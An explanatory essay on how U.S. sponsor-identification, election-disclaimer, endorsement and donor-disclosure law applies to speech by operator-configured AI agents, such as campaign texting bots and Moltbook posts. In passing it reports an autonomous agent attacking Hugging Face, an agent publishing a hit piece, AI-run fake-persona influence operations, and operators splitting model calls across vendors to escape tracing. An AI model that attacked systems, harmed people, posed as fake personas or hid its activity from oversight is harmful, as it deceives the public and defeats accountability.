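# Attribution and disclosure rules for speech produced by operator-configured AI agents

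## Who is speaking when an AI agent speaks

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and acts, including publishing text, with little step-by-step direction. Agents now post on social networks, text voters and argue in comment threads. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that configures it, runs it and holds its accounts. It may also speak on behalf of, or with money from, a separate party called the principal. Attribution and disclosure rules determine who must find out or disclose who these parties are. Legislators wrote much of this law before agents existed, for human speakers with hidden backers.

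Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where only agents may post and people may only watch, opened in January 2026. Within days, screenshots were circulating of agents that seemed to want encrypted channels hidden from people, and some news outlets described the talk as spontaneous. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one researcher traced the three most viral screenshots. Two led back to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. People who saw the screenshots in the news had little chance of telling whether they showed an agent improvising or an advertisement.

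### The chain of parties

Campaign texting involves most of the intermediaries that can separate a reader from whoever is responsible for a message. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for a House seat in West Virginia in the 2026 midterms, used AI chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI", according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

1. The campaign is the principal. It wants the votes and pays the bill.
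2. It may hire an intermediary, a person or firm standing between the principal and the visible speaker. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes several firms that sell AI texting to candidates, one of which had sent two and a half million messages by July.
3. Somebody acts as operator, quite possibly the same firm.
4. The operator writes the configuration: the standing instructions, the persona file, the tools and the schedule. In the campaigns CBS News describes, this means loading the agent with approved material and instructing it how to engage voters.
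5. When a voter replies, the agent's software usually sends the conversation, along with its instructions, to a model vendor. This is the company that hosts the language model and logs each call against an account.
6. The agent takes the text that comes back and sends it out.
7. A platform (a phone network, a social media company) delivers it.
8. The voter reads it.

A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text to a voter, and the AI takes over only when the voter engages. The conversation can therefore switch from a human to an AI without anything on the screen showing the change.

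Plenty of chains are shorter. A hobbyist with one agent is both principal and operator. Others are longer, with one intermediary hiring another. What each party ordinarily knows, and could produce if an investigator asked, looks something like this:

| Party | Knows | Holds |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Why the speech exists and what it cost | Contracts, invoices, approved talking points |
| Intermediary | Its client and whomever it hired, though not always the client's own backers | Client files, payments in both directions |
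| Operator | The configuration and any later instructions | Prompts, persona file, account credentials, run logs if it keeps them |
| Model vendor | What went into the model and what came out | A time-limited log of inputs, outputs, timestamps, sessions and accounts |
| Platform | Which account posted, and when | Sign-up details, login data, the messages |
| Reader | The text, the account name, any label | A message thread or a screenshot |

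The table omits the configuration and the agent because neither is a party that could answer a question, but both leave evidence, though it is fragile. According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), identity at the level of the agent consists of the system prompt, the persona file, the granted tools and the credentials, all of which can change. A saved persona file therefore establishes what the operator had configured on the day somebody saved it, which may not be the day of the post.

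The vendor's row comes from *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), which describes an "observability gap". The people an agent acts on can see its behaviour but not its model calls, while the vendor can see the calls and the accounts but not what the agent did with the output, so neither side can connect the two alone. The paper's example is an intrusion rather than speech. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in an evaluation it was running. It became clear that they were looking at the same agent only when the two investigations connected. Chocron and colleagues accept that platform records, payment trails and legal process already work for single incidents, but each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents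 can generate cases faster than these investigations can be completed.

The vendor's log is the most useful record in the table for an outsider, so it matters how easily it drops out.

- *No vendor.* U.S. officials and security researchers described influence campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel that ran on Chinese models anyone can download, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts and filled them with false posts. An operator who runs a downloaded model on its own machines leaves no log with anybody else.
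- *Too many vendors.* An operator can spread the calls around, as the anonymous person behind an agent called MJ Rathbun did, so that no one company had the full picture (The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives the operator's account).
- *A shared account.* Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, the credentials that identify a customer to a vendor. There the vendor's log leads to the organisation's door and stops.

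When a vendor hosts the model, it can act without waiting for a complaint. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that had used false-front journalists and a think tank to spread geopolitical messaging. In cases like these, the journalist or think tank that readers see is part of the disguise, and a reader who looks up the byline finds information planted by the operation.

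### Animator, author and principal

In "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that "Who is speaking?" combines three questions. The *animator*, or "sounding box", physically produces the utterance. The *author* chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is "someone whose position is established by the words that are spoken" and who is committed to their content, usually in a particular capacity such as office-holder or group member.

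In ordinary conversation, one person usually voices the words, chooses them, and is committed to what they say, so people rarely notice that these are three separate roles. Exceptions are common. Goffman's neatest example is the simultaneous interpreter, who voices a speech that a politician is committed to and that a third person often wrote.

People also split the roles on purpose. Teaching material from The Open University uses as an example the journalist Martin Bashir's interview with Diana, Princess of Wales, in which he raised delicate points by attributing them to "some newspapers". Gill (2023), in *Footing*, analyses a patient who raises the possibility of an AIDS test with her doctor by reporting, with some amusement, that her children worry about it. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) reports that Esteban Ponce de León of DFRLab, a group that studies disinformation, sees the same move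 in agents: a person programs an agent, the agent posts, the public takes the post for autonomous AI behaviour, and the person gains a "deniability shield".

When a campaign uses a texting agent, the animator is the agent, working through an account. The author is harder to identify, because Goffman's definition covers selecting both the sentiments and the words, which a human writer normally does together. The operator selected the sentiments, at least in outline, by loading approved positions and a persona. The model selected the words, one reply at a time, for a voter the operator had never heard of. The agent therefore separates author from animator, as any script does, and also splits the author's role between operator and model.

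A politician with a ghostwriter commits to a speech by reading it, at the latest while giving it. When an AI agent speaks for a politician, that step may never happen. CBS News reports that these agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. No campaign has the staff to read all the messages before they go out, yet voters see the candidate as committed to sentences that nobody on the campaign has read.

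(Disclosure law uses "principal" more broadly than Goffman did, for the party that pays or gives the orders. The two usually coincide. They come apart with a front group: the group's position is established by the words, while the money belongs to somebody else, and it is the somebody else whom disclosure rules are after.)

How much of an agent's speech the operator authors depends on the configuration. People create the accounts on Moltbook and write the prompts, but they do not necessarily direct each sentence. Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a firm that builds agent systems, therefore goes too far in saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction" there (MIT Technology Review, quoted in Schneier's *On Moltbook*). *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of operator control, from vague guidance such as "be helpful" to dictation of the exact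 text, place and time. When the operator dictates the text, the operator is the author in Goffman's full sense and the agent only relays the words. Authorship is less clear when the guidance is vague. *Between Puppet and Actor* (2025) considers a simulated town of 25 AI characters and asks whether a writer who sets every persona has authored a love drama that then develops by itself.

A reader cannot tell where a given post falls on that range by studying it. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that for any post an agent composed unprompted, some private instruction would have produced the same post, with the same wording, timing, community, votes and replies. The instruction might be something like "write about this topic, in this community's style, around this time". Everything an outsider can observe fits both histories, so the observations cannot show which one happened. Better detection software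 would not help, because the post does not record whether there was an instruction.

They offer this as a conjecture, and it has exceptions. An agent that reacts to a surprise event faster than a person could type an instruction was probably acting without one, though a slow reaction proves nothing either way. Some posts also leak private information. Pattern-matching flagged 26.8% of a corpus of 370,737 Moltbook posts as containing details such as credentials, locations or the operator's identity. That is a crude measure, and the absence of a leak proves nothing. More important for the law, the argument assumes that nobody outside can see the configuration, and much of the problem goes away once an investigator obtains it.

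### Is it a machine, who paid, and who directed it

Rules on disclosure answer three different questions, and an answer to one can leave the others wide open.

Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, NPR reports. That disclosure is useful, but it would do little for Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter who gets up to five political texts a day. She told NPR that even with an AI giving her personalised information, she would have "no idea who's on the other side of that". Moltbook is a site for AI agents, so its posts were already presented as machine speech, but screenshots from it still misled people.

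A "paid for by" line identifies who funded a message. It can be accurate even when readers don't know that software wrote the message, or that the named committee gave the job to a contractor who wrote the software's instructions.

*Who directed it?* A hobbyist or volunteer may direct an agent without any payment, and someone may pay for an agent's speech while giving it little direction. An account name is most likely to mislead on this question. Every Moltbook profile that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected included owner data, so a determined reader could often trace a post to an X account. The reader would still not know what the owner had told the agent to do, or how many other agents were directed from the same source. Euronews (2026) reported a finding by the security firm Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts managed the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Posts that appear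 to come from many independent speakers may therefore come from agents that one person configured.

### Attribution, disclosure, disclaimer, registration

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for a piece of speech. Disclosure means telling the audience, a regulator or a platform who is responsible. Either can happen without the other. A vendor that traces a harassing agent to a customer and quietly closes the account has attributed the speech without disclosing its source. A group that puts its own name on an advertisement has made a disclosure, but the advertisement remains unattributed if nobody checks whose money or orders are behind the name.

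The research literature on agents uses "attribution" in two narrower senses. Zerhoudi and colleagues use it to mean determining whether a human dictated a given post, while Chocron and colleagues use it to mean identifying which operator deployed the agent. A vendor's log helps with both questions because it records the account that sent the input and the input itself, which normally includes the instructions. The log doesn't show who was paying the operator, so an investigator needs contracts and bank records to find that out.

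Disclosure comes in two main forms. A disclaimer appears on the message itself, where readers see it as they read. It has to be short, and it is easily lost when someone crops a screenshot or pastes the text elsewhere. Registration is a filing with a regulator that can give many pages of detail on clients, fees and activities. The filing remains available however the message is copied, and enforcers can check it for falsehoods, but an ordinary reader will probably never open it. Agents make both forms harder to apply. A disclaimer works only if the operator builds it into the configuration and the agent reproduces it in every conversation. If a regulator wants copies of the speech, an agent that writes a different message to each voter leaves no single text to file.

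Three older bodies of law apply these forms to human speakers, but none was designed to address whether the speaker is a machine.

Sponsor identification rules and disclaimer rules for political advertising are meant to show who paid for a message that might otherwise pass for a broadcaster's or a neighbour's own view. They require the message itself to include words like "paid for by".

Donor disclosure rules are based on the fact that the payer named on a political advertisement may be spending other people's money. The more ambitious rules are meant to reveal the original source, the person whose money first entered the chain of transfers.

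The Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 United States law, covers foreign agents, people and firms that do political or publicity work in the country for a foreign principal. It is meant to reveal whom they work for and on what terms, mainly through filings with the Justice Department but also through labels on the material they distribute.

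## Sponsor identification and advertising disclaimers

Since the Radio Act of 1927, radio stations in the United States have had to tell listeners when somebody else paid for what they are hearing. According to the Federal Register's *Sponsorship Identification Requirements for Foreign Government-Provided Programming* (2021), Congress carried that duty over almost verbatim into section 317 of the Communications Act of 1934, which also covers television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses stations and enforces the 1934 Act.

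The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, requires a station to name during the broadcast anyone who "directly or indirectly" gives it money, a service or something else of value to air a programme. An ordinary commercial usually complies by naming the product, because the audience can tell it is an advertisement. Material given to the station free generally needs no announcement, but the FCC may require one for programmes on politics or controversial issues even if the station received only a free film or script.

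The 1934 wording had a hole in it. It covered payments to the station, so a record promoter who paid a disc jockey to play a song could leave the station with nothing to announce. The practice, known as payola, became a national scandal in the late 1950s. In 1960 Congress amended section 317 and added what is now section 507 of the Act, which makes people report such payments before the broadcast. The text on FindLaw sets up a kind of relay:

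- A station employee who takes money to air something must tell the station, and so must whoever paid.
- People who pay or take money to put something into a programme while it is in production must tell the payee's employer, the person who commissioned the programme, or the station.
- Anyone who supplies a programme must pass on whatever they know, or have heard from others in the chain, about payments of this kind.

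Failing to disclose payola is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. According to the FCC's guidance on payola, the payer and the recipient must each disclose it, so neither can use the other's duty as an excuse. The weak point is earlier in the production chain, because if a producer three steps from the station doesn't disclose a payment, everyone after that can pass the programme along in good faith with nothing to report.

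### Asking without checking

Section 317 also requires each station to "exercise reasonable diligence" to obtain the information it needs from its employees and the people it deals with directly. Courts have read that phrase narrowly. In *Loveday v. FCC* (1983), a station heard an undocumented claim that the supplier of material about smoking had ties to a tobacco company, and the supplier denied it, also without documents. Both the FCC and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews many agency decisions, thought the station did not need to do more, according to *NAB v. FCC*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment.

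In 2021 the FCC tried to expand its sponsor disclosure requirements. Stations already had to name a sponsor, but they did not have to disclose that the sponsor was working for a foreign state. The D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025) recounts that an arm of the Chinese government had used a subsidiary to lease almost all the airtime of a station in the Washington, D.C. area. The FCC also had information that Russia was paying middlemen to find airtime for its state media.

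The 2021 rule applied to leases, in which somebody buys a block of airtime and fills it. If a "foreign governmental entity" had provided the programme, the station had to name the entity and its country on air. To find out, the station had to:

1. tell the buyer about the disclosure rule;
2. ask whether the buyer was a foreign governmental entity;
3. ask whether the buyer knew of one further back in the chain of production and distribution that had given something to get the programme aired;
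4. look the buyer up in the Justice Department's register of foreign agents and in the FCC's own reports on foreign media outlets based in the country;
5. keep a record of all this.

TV Technology's *Foreign Sponsorship ID Rules Updated by FCC* reported that all the commissioners voted for the rule. The National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade body, objected that it burdened many stations in order to reach a few. The association sued over the database search in step four and won. The 2022 opinion, FindLaw's *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission*, relies on the word "from" in the statute. Congress told stations to obtain information "from" their employees and "from" the people they deal with directly, which does not include a government database. The judges called this "a duty of inquiry, not a duty of investigation", and added that stations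 are not responsible for the truth of what they are told.

The Notice & Comment post criticizes the ruling on two grounds. First, it argues that Congress may have named one method as a minimum, leaving the FCC free to add others. Second, it argues that Congress wrote the diligence clause with payola in mind, where a station's own employees usually knew about the payments. When a foreign government hides behind a front company, the employees don't know about it and the front company has reason to lie. The second argument seems to describe the problem correctly, but it is hard to support as an interpretation of the statute's text.

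The 2021 definition of a foreign governmental entity covers foreign governments, foreign political parties, registered foreign agents and foreign media outlets that have reported to the FCC. A search of the two lists would have caught a buyer who had registered with the Justice Department and then lied to a radio station about it, but not a front company that had never registered.

The FCC's replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Sponsorship Identification Requirements for Foreign Government-Provided Programming* (2024), lets a station choose between two methods. Under the certification option, the station and buyer each sign a dated statement, for which the FCC supplies one-page templates. Under the screenshot option, buyers search for their own names in the two databases and send the station a screenshot of the results. If a buyer repeatedly leases time from a station for the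 same programme, such as a church broadcasting its Sunday service, they need to do this only once a year.

If the buyer doesn't reply, the station may air the programme anyway and doesn't have to tell the FCC. If the question comes up later, the station only has to show that it made a reasonable effort to find out. The association sued again, and in August 2025 the D.C. Circuit rejected all of its arguments, writing that stations "must ask the right questions, not require the right answers".

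Two parts of that decision matter beyond radio. The association had also challenged the question about who is further back in the chain, which is the part of the rule best suited to finding a hidden backer. The court held that this challenge came too late and never ruled on whether the FCC had the power to require the question. On free speech, the court assumed that exacting scrutiny applied, which requires a disclosure rule to be substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored. The rule passed, partly because a one-page form or a screenshot is a small burden, though such a light requirement also lets a dishonest buyer through.

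The new certifications took effect for leases on June 7, 2026, after two postponements. They changed the paperwork more than the duty, since stations had been collecting written assurances on their own forms since March 2022, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *FCC Announces Effective Date of New Certifications from Buyers of Program Time*. The 2024 order had also extended the rule to issue advertisements and paid public service announcements. Brendan Carr, who later became the FCC's chairman, objected to including short advertisements in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting in Part* (2024). In May 2026 the FCC (2026) suspended the inquiry steps for those advertisements for up to two years, noting that its record showed no covered ones. For now, stations have no duty under this rule to ask whether a foreign government supplied such an advertisement, but a station that actually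 knows one did must still announce it.

### Election disclaimers

Federal election law puts the duty on the people paying. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires a disclaimer on a political committee's public advertising, its website, and any email it sends in more than 500 substantially similar copies. Other people and groups need one when their public advertising expressly calls for the election or defeat of a federal candidate or asks for contributions, and on broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election. The wording depends on who paid and whether a candidate agreed to it:

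| Who paid | What the message must state |
|---|---|
| The candidate's own committee | That the committee paid for it |
| Somebody else, with the candidate's authorisation | Who paid, and that the candidate's committee authorised it |
| Somebody else, without authorisation | Who paid, with a street address, telephone number or web address, and that no candidate authorised it |

Congress added requirements for radio and television advertisements in 2002. Under the "stand by your ad" provision, candidates must identify themselves and state their approval in their own voice. Television advertisements must also show the candidate and display the statement in writing for at least four seconds. In an outside group's advertisement, a spokesperson must say that the group "is responsible for the content of this advertising". In Goffman's terms, the provision forces the principal to commit to the words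 in public. A campaign skips that step when it uses a texting agent, and the provision does not apply to text messages.

Two old exceptions cover messages that have no room for a disclaimer. One applies to bumper stickers, pins, buttons, pens and "similar small items". The other applies to skywriting, water towers, clothing and other places where a disclaimer would be "impracticable". In a 2002 advisory opinion the FEC applied the small-items exception to text messages, which were then limited to 160 characters. According to *FEC Imposes New Disclaimer Requirements for Small Digital Ads*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the FEC also relaxed the rule for banner advertisements on phone screens, and the commissioners came to disagree about how far the exceptions should extend.

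The FEC settled part of the dispute over internet disclaimers in December 2022. Covington's *What You Need to Know About the FEC's New Internet Communications Disclaimer* (2023) explains that until then an internet advertisement needed a disclaimer only if somebody had paid to place it on another person's website, which left out most of what people see on a phone. The new rule, effective March 1, 2023 according to the FEC's *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022), also covers devices, applications and advertising platforms. It narrows the exception for lack of space as well. If a full disclaimer won't fit, or would take up more than a quarter of the advertisement, the payer can use a shorter one that gives its name and lets the reader click or hover for the rest. JD Supra's *FEC Imposes New Disclaimer Requirements* notes that some very small or brief advertisements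 are exempt even from that.

An earlier draft covered anything "placed or promoted for a fee" on a website, device, application, service or platform, but a version that appeared three days before the 5–0 vote dropped "promoted" and "service". Campaign Legal Center's *Questions Remain Regarding New FEC Digital Ad Rules* complained that nobody had explained the change. Lee Goodman, a former FEC chairman, welcomed it in the Washington Examiner's *FEC moves off massive ad regulation scheme* for solving the small-advertisement problem without regulating messages that people spread for free.

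### The influencer's own account

At the same meeting, the FEC asked the public whether to bring back "promoted for a fee". One of its examples was a person, such as an influencer or an employee, who is paid to republish a campaign's content. A year later, *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (Axios, 2023) described a draft under which paying a platform to boost a post would trigger the disclaimer, but paying an influencer to write a post and publish it on their own account would not. The FEC adopted its final rule on December 14, 2023, as part of a package titled "Technological Modernization", which *FEC Adopts New Rules for Internet Communications and Candidate Salaries* (Goodman, 2023) summarises.

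If a campaign pays an influencer $5,000 to praise its candidate in a post, FEC rules don't require the post to mention the payment. If the campaign then pays Instagram $50 to show the post to more people, the boosted post needs a disclaimer. The campaign must report its spending to the FEC either way, but a payment made through an agency may be listed under the agency's name.

The argument for the line is that it keeps the FEC away from what people write on their own accounts. It is also easy to apply, because a platform's invoice proves the boost. But the payment it covers matters less to readers. Followers who see a boosted post know that platforms sell advertising, but they have no such warning when someone they chose to follow is paid to post. In October 2025, Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asked the FEC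 to require disclaimers on political content that influencers create or promote for a fee. The FEC then lacked the quorum it needs to make rules.

### Endorsements

If the cooking influencer is paid to praise a saucepan, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if the endorsement is deceptive. Its Endorsement Guides, which it last revised in 2023, explain how it applies its power over deceptive commercial practices to testimonials, reviews and paid posts. The Guides are not binding rules, so the FTC still has to prove deception in each case.

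Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, an endorser must disclose a "material connection" with the seller, which is a link that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement and that the audience would not reasonably expect. The disclosure has to be clear and conspicuous. Money is the obvious link, but free products, a family tie, a job with the company or the chance of a prize can count too. Because audience expectations vary, the same person endorsing the same product may have to disclose a link in one setting but not in another. A tennis star who praises a brand in a television commercial need not mention the fee, because viewers assume there is one, but would have to disclose it in a talk-show interview, where viewers have no reason to assume it.

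The 2023 revision made clear that the test covers fictional endorsers. Under the new definition, an endorser "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution", which includes virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that some brands use in place of people. Because the definition depends on how the speaker appears to the audience, a company can't avoid the test by showing that no human endorser was involved. A persona run by an AI agent easily fits the definition. Such a persona may also have a worse problem than the undisclosed link, because under the Guides, an endorsement should reflect somebody's honest experience, and the persona has no experience of the product it praises.

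Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, responsibility extends to advertisers, endorsers and intermediaries such as advertising agencies and review brokers. Advertisers should tell their endorsers what to disclose, monitor them and act when they don't comply, which is much more than radio stations have to do about the people who buy their airtime. Even so, audits keep finding paid posts without disclosures.

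The FTC's 2016 case against the department store Lord & Taylor illustrates the kind of evidence that can prove a failure to disclose paid endorsements. To launch a clothing line, the company gave 50 fashion influencers the same paisley dress and paid each of them between $1,000 and $4,000 to post a photograph of themselves wearing it on Instagram on one weekend. Their contracts required them to tag the company and use its hashtag, and staff approved the posts in advance. The contracts did not require them to disclose the payment, and none of the posts did. The campaign reached 11.4 million users, and the dress sold out. Lord & Taylor settled without a fine and agreed to monitor its endorsers.

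Most of that evidence was the company's own paperwork, which recorded who paid, what the posts had to contain and who approved them. An operator's configuration could serve the same purpose if the FTC obtained it. However, the Guides cover only praise for a product or company, not for a candidate. A campaign that hires a persona to speak for it on the persona's own account therefore falls outside both the FTC's test and the FEC's internet rule.

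### Where an operator slips through

**Payment for placement.** Most of these duties start when someone pays whoever controls the space, such as the station in section 317 or the website or platform in the FEC's internet rule. An operator with a few hundred free accounts never buys space. A group that hires a firm to run those accounts pays for software, labour and talking points, and it can fairly argue from the 2023 decision on influencers that none of this is a fee for placement. Section 507 is the exception because it covers payments to the people who produce a programme as well as those who air it, but it applies only to broadcasting.

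The email rule has a related problem because it counts "substantially similar" messages, a phrase that suits a template with the voter's name filled in. An agent that writes each email afresh from one set of talking points may never send 500 that closely resemble each other. The FEC could argue that the shared instructions make the messages similar, but it would need to see those instructions to do so.

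The small-format exceptions are designed for single items with fixed space, such as a button or a 160-character text. An agent usually has more space. It can name its payer in its first reply, repeat the name when a voter asks, or link to a page with the full details. The exceptions apply to each item separately, but there is little reason to excuse a forty-message conversation from disclosure because each message is short.

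A platform that had the same duty as a broadcaster would ask its account holders whom they worked for and accept their answers. This would have some use, because honest firms would answer truthfully and investigators who later found the money would have a signed and dated lie to start from. But stations lease time to a limited number of buyers, each with an agreement on file, while people on Moltbook ran agents by the dozen. An operator willing to invent a thousand personas could easily give a false answer for each one.

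## Tracing donors through intermediaries

Under federal election law, nobody may make a contribution in another person's name, knowingly let their own name be used for one, or knowingly accept one (U.S. Code, *Contributions in name of another prohibited*, 2020). Lawyers call the go-between a conduit or straw donor. In the classic case, an employer asks ten employees to donate to a candidate and then pays them back. The candidate's report lists ten real people as small donors and omits the employer, who has also evaded the limit on what one person may give. In *Contributions in the Name of Another are Strictly Prohibited* (2014), the FEC warns campaign treasurers that reimbursing a donor can lead to large civil penalties and jail.

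The ban is easiest to enforce when an investigator can show that the named donor did not supply the money. That is harder when the go-between is an organisation, which can claim the money was its own by the time it made the gift. In 2011 a company called W Spann LLC gave $1 million to a super PAC backing Mitt Romney for president. (A super PAC is a committee that may raise unlimited sums if it spends them independently of candidates.) The company was a few weeks old and dissolved within months. A former colleague of Romney's came forward as the donor only after reporters started asking. The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation, but in 2016 the commissioners split three to three, which closed the case. The commissioners who voted no argued that donors had not had fair notice that the ban covered gifts through companies.

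Hacking But Legal's *Paid, Hidden, and Legal* argues that hidden foreign money is a felony while identical domestic money is "perfectly lawful". This is too broad, because a domestic donor who knowingly uses a straw donor to fund a super PAC also commits a crime. The essay's argument is stronger for money that never counts as a "contribution".

### The general gift

Super PACs must name everyone who gives them more than $200 in a year. Nonprofit groups, such as 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisations, may spend on elections as long as that isn't their main purpose, and they generally don't have to make their donors public. Since 2020 they haven't had to give the names to the tax authorities either. If a nonprofit gives a super PAC $5 million, the super PAC accurately reports the nonprofit as the donor, and the public generally can't see who funded the nonprofit.

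A nonprofit that buys its own advertisements for or against a federal candidate has to report the spending and some of its donors. The statute covers people who gave more than $200 "for the purpose of furthering an independent expenditure", meaning spending made without a candidate's involvement. A 1980 FEC regulation changed "an" to "the reported". Under that wording, a group had to name only donors who gave for the advertisement in the report, which donors almost never do.

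Under this earmarking test, disclosure depends on the instructions attached to the gift. *CREW v. FEC* showed how little disclosure the 1980 version required. At a fundraising event in August 2012, the Republican strategist Karl Rove told donors that someone had offered up to $3 million in matching money for the Senate race in Ohio. Rove's nonprofit, Crossroads GPS, raised about $1.3 million in response, spent more than $6 million on the race, and named no donors. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, complained to the FEC. The agency's lawyers thought the regulation did not require the names because nobody had given for a specific advertisement. The commissioners deadlocked again.

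CREW sued, and a federal judge struck down the regulation in 2018. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 2020. Since then, a group that reports independent expenditures has had to name people who gave it more than $200 to influence federal elections, whether or not they gave for a particular advertisement.

The ruling did not cover gifts for general support. The statute covers "contributions", which it defines as those made to influence a federal election, and FEC guidance after the 2018 decision interpreted that as money earmarked for political purposes. A donor who knows from news reports that a nonprofit runs texting agents in Senate races can give it $2 million for "general support" and stay off its reports if neither the nonprofit's request nor the donor's reply mentions elections. The rule is narrower still for broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election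 without asking for votes. In 2016, the D.C. Circuit upheld an FEC regulation requiring groups to name only donors who gave to further those advertisements.

### Eleven million dollars in California

In October 2012 a California committee reported an $11 million gift from Americans for Responsible Leadership, a little-known Arizona nonprofit. The committee was fighting Proposition 30, a tax increase, and supporting Proposition 32, which would have restricted unions' political fundraising. The money had come a long way:

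1. Donors, many of them Californians, gave to Americans for Job Security, a trade association in Virginia. They expected it to pay for advertisements about the issues, which would not expose their names.
2. The fundraisers then decided that they needed advertisements asking for votes, which would expose the names. Americans for Job Security sent more than $24 million to the Center to Protect Patient Rights, another Arizona nonprofit, in the expectation that other groups would send money back to California.
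3. The Center funded Americans for Responsible Leadership.
4. Americans for Responsible Leadership gave the $11 million to the committee.

A parallel route went from the Center through an Iowa nonprofit and delivered $4.08 million to a second California committee.

Common Cause complained to the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign regulator, which demanded records from Americans for Responsible Leadership. The nonprofit refused, and the regulator went to court. On November 4, two days before the election, the California Supreme Court ordered the nonprofit to hand the records over. The next day, the nonprofit said in a letter that it was only an intermediary, that the Center was another, and that the true source was Americans for Job Security. The regulator called this the largest case of campaign money laundering in the state's history.

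On election day, voters therefore knew the names of three organisations but no individual donors. The state investigated for another year, and in October 2013 the Center and Americans for Responsible Leadership agreed to pay $1 million in a settlement that treated the failure to report as inadvertent or at worst negligent. The payment was less than 7% of the $15.08 million involved. The state also demanded that the two committees pay it sums equal to what they had received.

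The regulator had unusual advantages, with only a few transfers to trace, all large and made within weeks of each other, and a court willing to act on a Sunday. Even so, the regulator did not trace the money to the original donors before the election. Those donors had also given for a purpose that the law did not treat as a campaign contribution, so the "true source" named in the letter was itself an organization funded by others.

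### Original-source rules

Arizona's Voters' Right to Know Act, which 72% of voters approved in 2022, mostly sets aside the donor's intent. It traces spending back to the original source of the money. The Arizona Supreme Court explained how the law works in *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026).

The Act applies to a "covered person", meaning a person or group that spends more than $50,000 on campaign media in statewide races, or $25,000 in other races, during one election cycle. The definition excludes people who spend only their own money. A covered person must report each original source of more than $5,000 and each intermediary that passed on more than $5,000. Original money is a person's own funds or a business's income. A nonprofit therefore can't present itself as the source of money that others donated to it, as happened at the end of the California chain.

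Anyone who gives a covered person more than $5,000 for campaign media must be able to name each person who supplied more than $2,500 of it and every group the money passed through. They must keep records of this for five years.

Before spending donors' money on campaign media, the group must tell them that it may do so and may have to disclose their names, and then wait 21 days unless they agree in writing sooner. Donors who opt out stay private, and the group can't spend their money on campaign media. It can still use their gifts for other expenses, such as rent, which frees other money for advertisements. But the freed money has to come from donors who did not opt out, so a group whose donors all opt out has nothing to spend on campaign media.

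Disclosure is weakest at the intermediary, because a donor of money has to name its sources only if the covered person asks in writing. The court observed that, "notably, and curiously", nothing expressly requires anyone to ask. Radio stations that lease airtime, by contrast, do have to ask.

The Act can cover more of an AI agent operator's spending than the FEC's internet rule, which depends on a payment for placement. *Verified Complaint Under the Voters' Right to Know Act* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of campaign media spending, which includes research, design, production, data analytics and "any other activity" done in preparation for a public communication about an election. A firm's fee for configuring a persona could count even if the persona posts from a free account, although the posts would still have to qualify as public communications. The Act's thresholds are less suitable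 because they are set for groups that buy television time and mailers. An operator with a rented model and free accounts might influence a local race for much less than $25,000.

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of rule differ. A property developer gives the Lakeside Fund, a nonprofit, $600,000 for general support. A retired dentist gives Lakeside $200,000 with a letter asking it to spend the money on the governor's race. Five hundred members give $200 each. Lakeside sends all $900,000 to the Hillside Fund as a general grant, and Hillside spends it on advertisements and a texting agent in the governor's race. In this example, Hillside asks Lakeside where the money came from, and nobody opts out.

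| Source of the money | Amount | Hillside's report under an earmarking rule | Hillside's report under an original-source rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $600,000 | Not named | Named |
| Dentist | $200,000 | Not named | Named |
| 500 members | $100,000 | Not named | Not named (below the threshold) |
| Lakeside, passing on all of it | $900,000 | Not named | Named as intermediary |

The earmarking rule traces none of the money, while the original-source rule traces $800,000 of it, or 89%. The dentist gave instructions to Lakeside, but Lakeside attached none to its grant. If Lakeside had written "for the governor's race" on the grant, the earmarking rule would have identified only Lakeside.

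Now suppose the developer sets up 250 companies and each gives Lakeside $2,400. The total is still $600,000, but each gift falls below the $2,500 at which Lakeside has to identify a source. Arizona bans splitting up transactions to avoid reporting, so this would be illegal, but someone would still have to notice that the 250 companies had the same owner.

### California's labels and the federal bills

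California responded to the 2012 case with a compromise, a 2014 law requiring nonprofits that spend more than set amounts on state campaigns to report donors even if the donors gave no instructions. Each nonprofit works backward from its most recent gifts until they cover the spending, an accounting method known as "last in, first out". Which donors it reports can therefore depend on who gave last.

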